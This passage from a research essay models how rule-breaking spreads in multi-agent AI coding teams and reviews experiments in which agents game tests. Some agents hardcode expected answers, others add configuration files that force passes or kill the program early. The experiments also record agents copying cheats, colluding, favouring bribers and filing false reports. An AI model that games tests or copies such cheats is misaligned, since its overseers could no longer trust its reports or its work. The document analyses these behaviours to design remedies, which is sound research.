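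Before relying on a = 0, an operator can remove the penalties for a while, as described earlier, to check that the agents stay honest without them. The agents must also stay honest when others cheat. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, but nearly all of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

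## Violations that spread by copying

In Kułakowski's basic model, a complier that sees a violation either starts to punish or carries on as before. AI agents that see a violation often break the rule themselves. A visible violation can therefore lead other agents to break the rule as well as to punish, so punishment has to be more effective to maintain compliance.

### How one cheat spread through Vaid's teams

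Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most of the agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each problem had one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent made the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

Cheating rose from 7% to 94% when agents saw an accepted cheat, but it also began without an example to copy. In teams of 4 and 16, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

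A single accepted cheat had most of the effect that three had:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing what the system had accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted correct code. On the first problem, when these honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

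Copying doesn't explain all of the cheating, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had. They may have done so after seeing correct code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, and none of the 3,055 submissions for the networks' second problem was a cheat.

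### Rejecting a cheat is not costly punishment

In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read each submission. It rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

This doesn't show that peer punishment fails, because no agent in the 17 experiments could give something up to punish a teammate. The reviewer gave up nothing by rejecting a cheat, and the cheating agent lost only the acceptance it had tried to get. The 172 agents were onlookers that nobody had punished. The results measure copying, so they contain no estimate of b, c or e and can't show how much punishment would have made agents keep the rule.

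### The boundary with copying

Copying needs one more term in the violators' equation. The term is an addition made here and does not come from Kułakowski's paper:

dz/dt = a x + k x z − b z y

dy/dt = −c y z + e x z

The copying rate k is how fast compliers become violators because they have seen a violation, measured when everyone around them is cheating. Punishers see violations too, but in the equations they don't copy them while they are still punishing.

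As in the basic model, the group can come to rest with some compliance only if e x = c y. Putting x = c y / e into the first equation and dividing by y gives:

a c / e + k c z / e − b z = 0

The share of violators is therefore:

z = a c / (b e − k c)

This is below 1 only if b e is greater than a c + k c, so the boundary moves from b e = a c to:

b e = (a + k) c

Counting a lone punisher's recruits gives the same result. The punisher still leaves 1 + b/c compliers before it drops out. But each complier is now surrounded by cheats it might copy, so the probability that it starts punishing before it breaks the rule falls from e / (a + e) to e / (a + k + e).

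When a = 0.05, k = 0.9, c = 0.6 and e = 1, the rule survives without copying if b is above 0.03. With copying, b has to be above 0.57, which is 19 times as high. The values of a and k loosely follow Vaid's results, in which few agents cheated unprompted and most did after seeing an accepted cheat.

| Punishment effect (b) | Violators without copying | Violators with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 100% |
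| 0.3 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.57 | 5% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.84 | 4% | 10% |

Copying also makes violations fall more steeply beyond the boundary. Raising b from 0.57 to 0.84, an increase of about half, cuts violations from 100% to 10%. In the basic model, the same drop takes a tenfold increase in b. This could be one reason people's contributions changed more sharply in Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment than the basic model predicts.

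In the formula, two visible cheats are twice as persuasive as one, which doesn't fit Vaid's agents. If each complier instead sees the work of six others and is as likely to copy after seeing one cheat as after seeing six, the boundary stays at b = 0.57, but at b = 0.84 about 68% of the group still cheats, not 10%. Reducing violations to 10% would take a b of about 2.8.

### Why tests of single agents underestimate the punishment needed

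An agent tested alone sees no violations to copy, so the test measures a but not k. In a team close to collapse, compliers turn into violators at the rate a + k. In the illustration, an operator who had tested only single agents would expect 10% violators at b = 0.3, but the whole team would end up cheating.

In the example team from the measurement trials, b e was 2.0 times a c, so the team collapses once k reaches a, which was 0.03 per task. In a team where everyone cheated, an agent would notice 0.8 cheats per task, so the team would collapse if compliers had a 3.75% chance of copying each cheat they noticed. In a provocation trial with 400 compliers, that rate would produce only 15 more copiers than in the control group. Of Vaid's agents, 34% cheated after seeing a cheat, which had nearly always been rejected. That rate is about nine times as high, though their tasks and model were different.

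Copying also limits what extra reviewers can achieve. If p(k) is the probability that a complier copies a cheat it notices, and f is again the meeting frequency, the ratio becomes:

b e / ((a + k) c) = f × p(b) × p(e) / ((p(a) + f × p(k)) × p(c))

Doubling the number of reviewers no longer doubles the ratio, because each added reviewer might learn the cheat instead of reporting it. The ratio stays below p(b) × p(e) / (p(k) × p(c)), however many reviewers there are. With the example team's numbers, this limit is under 1 if p(k) is above 7.5%, and then no number of reviewers could sustain the rule.

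### Copying differs between models and situations

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it saw one. All five OpenAI models and both open models in the experiments cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

The companies' models rank differently in other experiments. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models until they cheated, then showed other models examples of the cheating models' accepted code from different tasks. One kind of cheat was a configuration file that made failing tests report a pass. With five examples from an agent that mainly used this cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 73.6% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 15.7% and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%. Opus 4.7 cheated in only 15.2% when the examples mainly used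 a bare command that ended the program before the tests could fail. Hu and colleagues suggest that the file looked like reusable test equipment, while the command had no apparent connection with the task.

A low cheating rate on the first attempt can also be misleading, because a model may cheat when it retries. When GPT-5.5 failed at first and could revise its code after reading the error messages, it then cheated in 14.5% of those cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. An operator therefore needs to measure k over a whole task, including retries.

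In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave every agent in a team a different impossible task, so no agent could reuse a teammate's solution. They ran 420 teams of three agents. Each team also had a scripted fourth member that admitted cheating, described honest work or stayed silent.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
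|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All seven models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

The cheating teammate raised the overall cheating rate by only about three percentage points, mainly because most models either never cheated or already cheated nearly all the time. The teammate also often spoke too late to influence GPT-5.6 Sol, which in 86% of cases had already written the faulty test's expected answer into its code. When a is this high, copying can add few violations.

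The two Claude models told the user about the teammate's cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and none of the other models did so in more than 20%. The agents gave up nothing by reporting, so it was not costly punishment. But the difference suggests that the same visible cheat can produce mainly copying in one model and mainly provocation in another. If the Claude agents also reported when doing so used up part of their budget, they would come close to being committed punishers.

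### Do agents copy permission or a method?

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may infer from an accepted cheat that the team allows cheating, or they may learn from it how to pass a test that correct code fails. Withdrawing the acceptance should largely stop the copying if agents took it as permission, but if they needed the method, they can still use it after a rejection.

Several results suggest that agents copy cheating because they take it to be permitted. They copied the same cheat much more often when the record showed it as accepted, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The sentence about acceptance alone raised cheating, even when there was no cheat to learn from. Vaid also trained a detector on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, with a scale on which 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told explicitly that it could cheat. Agents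 scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels.

Agents also repeated a cheating teammate's excuse. Ozer and colleagues scripted one agent to cheat and say that everyone did it. Of the agents that heard this and cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal in their own words, compared with 3.4% of the agents that cheated alongside a silent teammate. Some called it "the team norm". This fits *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), which found that up to five of six models conformed both to fit in with a group and because they took its choices as evidence of what was correct.

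But permission can't explain all of the cheating. In Vaid's networks, cheating spread without any acceptance labels. Showing lone agents a working cheat as anonymous code raised cheating from 4 to 12 of 60 cases, and telling them it came from an accepted teammate made no further difference. The agents that cheated after the reviewer's rejections had even less reason to think cheating was allowed.

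Hu and colleagues compared cheats with and without comments justifying them. They calculated how fast cheats spread from one agent's accepted work to the next agent's, while cheats are still rare:

growth factor = n θ / u

Here n is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the probability that it cheats when one of the examples is a cheat, and u is the probability that its code passes without cheating when none of the examples are cheats. Cheats spread if the factor is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, the factor was 3.4 (95% range 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheats came with a justification and below 1 when they didn't.

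Both explanations are probably right. Agents copy a cheat much more when it is accepted or comes with a persuasive excuse, but a method that works can spread without either. An operator who measures k should therefore show agents the cheat as it would appear in the team's log, with the same labels and comments.

### Warnings and visible penalties

Warnings from honest agents slowed the copying. Vaid gave agents an unlabelled record in which one of six teammates had cheated, and 61 of 80 agents cheated. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 with two warnings. In the large networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them.

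After the same warning, 82% of agents still cheated when the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled. The warning's placement also mattered. A note in the record, above an honest agent's code, reduced copying of an accepted cheat only from 81 to 78 of 84 cases.

Warnings lower k in the equations. They don't count as punishment because they take nothing from the cheating agent. One warning reduced the unlabelled cheat by about four-fifths, and cutting k by that proportion would lower the b needed in the illustration from 0.57 to 0.14.

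This assumes that the warnings continue however many agents cheat. If only honest agents post them, there is hardly anyone left to warn the others near collapse. Suppose warnings reduce copying in proportion to the share of honest agents, so that the copying rate is k z instead of k. The group can then come to rest where:

a + k z² = b e z / c

With the illustration's values, collapse remains stable up to b = 0.57, but from about b = 0.25 the group can also settle into keeping the rule. At b = 0.4, a group that starts with few violators ends with about 8% violators, while one that starts near collapse stays there. Between those two thresholds, warnings from honest agents can protect a rule that most agents still keep, but they can't revive one that nearly everyone breaks.

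De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that the opinion a group settles on can also depend on where it starts. They showed each agent what the rest of its group thought and asked it to choose one of two opinions. For more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the opinion the model was less inclined to choose. In one case, 35 agents that never changed their minds joined a group of 50 and won it over. The group kept its new opinion after they left. The agents in this study could neither cheat nor punish, so it supports only the idea that copying can keep a group stuck on an opinion.

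A warning from the operator remains in place even as honest agents disappear. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) developed messages that persuaded agents to adopt a belief and pass it on, and tested them in teams of six coding agents. The beliefs ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over people. Adding a brief warning about such messages to an agent's standing instructions made the agent almost immune to them. If a similar warning worked against cheating, it would lower k even near collapse, and so move the boundary.

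Visible penalties also affect onlookers. In Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% after Vaid added one line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheating agent. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers under an environmental regulation that made compliance expensive. When enforcement was weak, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. Telling Nemotron 3 Super that another agent had escaped an audit lowered its compliance by 41 percentage points.

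In these cases an auditor or the state imposed the penalty, not a peer. If peer punishment also deters onlookers, the norm game underestimates its effect. But near collapse almost every violation goes unpunished, so onlookers see few penalties. Visible peer punishment would then reduce violations where the rule survives, without changing the conditions under which it collapses.

### Honest work can spread too

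Agents sometimes copy compliance as well. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model that never cooperated in groups of its own kind cooperated 99.5% of the time alongside four Claude agents, even though nobody enforced it.

The equations can include this by letting violators return to compliance at a rate h when they meet agents that keep the rule, whether or not those agents punish. The boundary then becomes:

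(b + h) e = (a + k − h) c

With h = 0.3, a third of the copying rate in the illustration, the required b falls from 0.57 to 0.09. Honest examples reform violators directly, and each new complier can then win over others.

This strong effect of honest examples depends on the assumption that a single honest agent can influence a group of violators. The Qwen agent had four cooperative partners, and with two defectors and no enforcer, the other agents could not get the defectors to cooperate. If violators follow honest examples only when most of the group is honest, h is zero near collapse and the boundary returns to b e = (a + k) c.

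## Choosing a remedy when peer punishment is too weak

With copying, a rule survives only if b e is greater than (a + k) c. An operator whose team falls short can raise b or e, or lower c, a or k. For the example team from the measurement trials, the ratio of b e to (a + k) c was 2.0 before copying. If its compliers also copy 10% of the cheats they notice, k is 0.08 per task and the ratio falls to 0.55. The basic model then predicts that everyone ends up cheating.

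### Stronger sanctions (b)

Raising a penalty is easy if it is a number in a settings file, but b rises only if agents cheat less afterwards. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested sanctions on ten Grok agents in a simulated town, where agents could punch, intimidate or rob one another and set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the program penalised the offender if the report was proven. In five runs, the chance of proof came from Australian police figures, such as 49% for intimidation and 21% for theft. In five others, the program used a signed record of every action to decide whether a report was proven.

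| | Uncertain proof | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Reports proven | 21 of 50 (42%) | 36 of 39 (92%) |
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by the nine agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

One agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict. It committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. For Anchor, b was close to zero, so a larger penalty would probably have changed nothing. The other agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, but their prompts also included a warning that a reported crime was always proven. The warning alone may have deterred them, which would correspond to a lower a in the norm game.

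A penalty also has to be large enough to offset the violations that nobody reports. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. Agents reported only a third of crimes, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the expected loss at about 69 points with the signed record and 34 without it. By the same calculation, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points with the record, and about 500 without it, to outweigh the gain from intimidation.

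### Free or automatic punishment (c)

If the operator refunds the budget agents spend on reporting, c should fall and agents will have less reason to stop reporting. But agents may also use free reports to attack rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for free while they competed for votes on social media, for chatbot users or for fish. Any report removed its target. Half the agents were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, with no training on reporting. In the social media and chatbot settings, these agents filed many false reports against rivals, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing game their reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing hurt them too. An operator should therefore expect more false reports if coding agents compete for credit.

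The most consistent of the five systems that Ye and Steinhardt tested gives each agent a reliability score and uses a small model to check reports:

score = (2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + penalty for false reports)

The first false report adds w to the penalty, the second adds 2w, and so on. With w = 3, a new agent's score starts at 2/3 and drops to 1/3 after one false report. The agent then needs six true reports to get back to 2/3, or 18 if it has filed two false ones. Reports from agents with low scores count for less. This system came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. A harsher system, which removed any agent whose report failed the check, also removed honest agents that had made mistakes.

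Software can also do the punishing, so that no agent has to give up some of its own payoff to punish another. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of AI firms that repeatedly chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by taking one product each. A governance graph publicly listed the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what moved it between them. A program with no language model watched the market and applied the graph. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%, and firms could earn back their good standing.

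Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules, in 44% when the prompt only banned collusion, and in 6% with the governance graph. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It punished firms for the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion, so some firms may have learned to avoid showing those signs instead of competing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

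Automatic penalties also remove the collapse phase from the equations, because they continue when there are no punishers left. If they return violators to compliance at a rate m and nobody else punishes, the group settles where

a (1 − z) + k z (1 − z) = m z

Suppose software detects half of the example team's cheats and its penalties work as well as teammates' reports. Then m is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 per task, and the share of violators settles at 25% even if no agent files a report.

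Giving one agent the power to fine is riskier than giving it to a fixed program. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 public goods games in which one of five players was a leader who could fine the others. In some games, members could also offer the leader private payments. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined members who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points, but only 1.8 points if those members had offered a payment. Telling leaders to put the group's earnings first lowered these averages to 2.3 and 0.7, but leaders still favoured members who had offered payments. Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered bribes, but their leaders often fined so heavily that the fines used up much of the gains from cooperation.

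Publishing every contribution, offer and fine didn't solve this. When Baltaji and Varshney added a scripted player that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point each round, publishing this information significantly lowered group earnings in five of the six combinations of model and leader's instructions, by 4.5% to 15.2%. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, members could see that paying the leader worked, and they offered far more themselves.

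### Getting agents to object (e)

Agents may fail to report because reporting is inconvenient. In an earlier study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents had to walk to a police station to file a report, and they reported 16% of crimes with uncertain proof and 4% with the signed record. When they could report from anywhere, both rates rose to about 33%. The equivalent for the coding team would be a reporting tool that opens with each submission, which is easy to add.

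Developers can also prompt agents to report every cheat they see, and an agent that always obeys is a committed punisher. This takes little effort, but it won't help if punishment doesn't change how violators behave, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Training could make agents report more reliably, but it would take much more work.

More reports can also bring more retaliation, which raises c. Over the ten runs in the table, offenders in the simulated town committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

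### Leaving less to gain by cheating (a)

If agents can't break a rule, or gain nothing by breaking it, nobody needs to punish them. In eight runs of the simulated town, agents attempted 124 crimes, and the software blocked them all. It could detect forbidden actions, such as a punch, but not misleading content in permitted messages. In the coding team, a read-only test file would stop agents from editing the tests, but not from writing the expected answers into their code.

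Sometimes the temptation comes from the operator's own wording. In Vaid's experiments, a sentence about accepted code raised cheating, and an operator can easily delete a sentence like that.

A mediator can remove the opportunity to cheat in a trade. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents over 200 rounds. Each agent produced one of three goods, needed the other two, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Starting in round 51, a total of 16 programs that always cheated joined in three waves. If both partners handed a trade to the mediator, its software delivered both partners' goods, so neither could cheat.

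| Mechanism | Average earnings of honest agents, rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents choose their trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court with a filing fee | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

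Costly sanctions, which took three points from the target for each point spent, came last. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free-riding, but that can't be the whole explanation. Agents that ignored sanctions should have earned about as much as those with messages only, yet the agents that could sanction were far behind before the first cheating program arrived. They may have sanctioned one another too much, since each point spent destroyed four in total.

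Each mechanism had only one run, so small differences in the table mean little. When Ng and Shen replaced the cheating programs with language-model saboteurs, the first version raised honest agents' earnings by 14% and the most damaging version lowered them by 13%. The gap between the mediator and costly sanctions is much larger than either change.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms across six language models and four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. Agents were told to maximise their own points. Scores run from 0 (nobody cooperated) to 1 (everybody did). The last column shows the score after a simulation in which users moved to the models that earned the most points.

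| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation: a new partner each round, with a record of its past choices | 0.23 to 0.32 | – |
| Repetition: the same partners for many rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation: a third party plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts: agreed payments that depend on what each player does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

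Selection by payoff removes punishers from Axelrod's game, but it strengthened cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' tests, because cooperating raised an agent's payoff once the mechanism was in place. An operator who copies the top-scoring agents therefore has good reason to prefer this kind of mechanism to peer punishment. The tests did not include costly punishment, so we can't tell from the scores how it would have ranked.

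Contracts ranked first in Tewolde and colleagues' games, but in Ng and Shen's simulation the market with contracts did worse than the market with only messages. This is probably because Ng and Shen's traders had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal, while Tewolde and colleagues' agents voted on one contract and then played a short game. The traders using contracts completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the messages-only market, and broke 21% of the contracts that came due.

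### Less exposure to violations (k)

An operator can reduce copying by keeping cheats, or the labels marking them as accepted, out of the log that coding agents read. Unless the operator filters carefully, the agents also lose what they might have learned from teammates' honest work.

Hiding cheats from everyone would weaken peer punishment further, because agents can't report what they don't see. If the example team's agents noticed half as many cheats, f would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and the ratio would drop from 0.55 to 0.43. The operator should instead let reviewers see every submission but give them no coding tasks on which they could reuse a cheat. A standing warning would take even less work, but its effect on cheating needs testing.

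### Where peer punishment has the advantage

Most of these remedies need someone all the agents' owners trust. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens without such a party by dividing their ten agents among three organisations. One organisation ran the platform that refused crimes and judged reports. While that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. In five runs where it followed a script for cheating, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and rejected all 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents.

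When each organisation checked a shared, signed record for itself, the same script produced no crimes and no false convictions. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and the agents had no way to attack it. Even so, the experiment shows how much can depend on the honesty of whoever runs a platform.

Peer punishment needs no such platform. An agent that catches another company's agent cheating can, without anyone's permission, refuse to share work with it or use its own resources to expose it. It can also object to a kind of cheating that no programmer foresaw. Ye and Steinhardt argue similarly for peer reports on open platforms, where central monitoring of every agent is hard to scale. Repeated dealings between the same partners also need no trusted central authority, but they help less when partners keep changing. The case for peer punishment is weaker in a coding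 team with one operator, where it mainly catches what the software misses.

### A decision procedure for the coding team

The operator first makes the test file read-only, then works on the cheats that remain. As before, the counts are invented.

1. Measure the rates. The trials give p(a) = 3%, p(b) = 30%, p(c) = 20%, p(e) = 5% and p(k) = 10%, and f is 0.8.
2. Compute the margin. The ratio is 0.55, so the team is heading for collapse. The table shows how far each probability would have to move if the others stayed the same. The last column comes from z = a c / (b e − k c).

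| Probability | Now | To avoid collapse | To reach 90% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violator reforms after a report, p(b) | 30% | Above 55% | Impossible |
| Punisher stops after paying, p(c) | 20% | Below 11% | 3% or less |
| Complier starts reporting, p(e) | 5% | Above 9% | 32% or more |
| Complier starts cheating unprompted, p(a) | 3% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Complier copies a cheat, p(k) | 10% | Below 3.75% | Impossible |

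3. Pick the cheapest change that is large enough. Editing the instructions is nearly free, so the operator deletes the sentence about accepted code and adds a warning against copying cheats. New trials show that p(a) has fallen to 1% and p(k) to 2%. The ratio rises to 2.3, and the basic model predicts 23% violators. But if provocation fades as cheating spreads, the team still collapses. The operator therefore also refunds verified reports, which lowers p(c) to 5%. The ratio is now 9.2, and both versions of the model allow the team to settle at about 5% violators. Each agent would then file a report about once in 60 tasks, so the refunds would cost little.
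4. Retest from both starting states. Half the trials begin with an honest log. The other half begin with a log full of unreported cheats and a team in which 90% cheat, 5% comply and 5% report. From the bad start, the basic model predicts about 11% violators after 100 tasks and 7% after 200.

If most agents in the bad-start trials are still cheating after 200 tasks while the other teams stay honest, the operator has to keep the new settings and be ready to clear the log and the agents' memories after a collapse.
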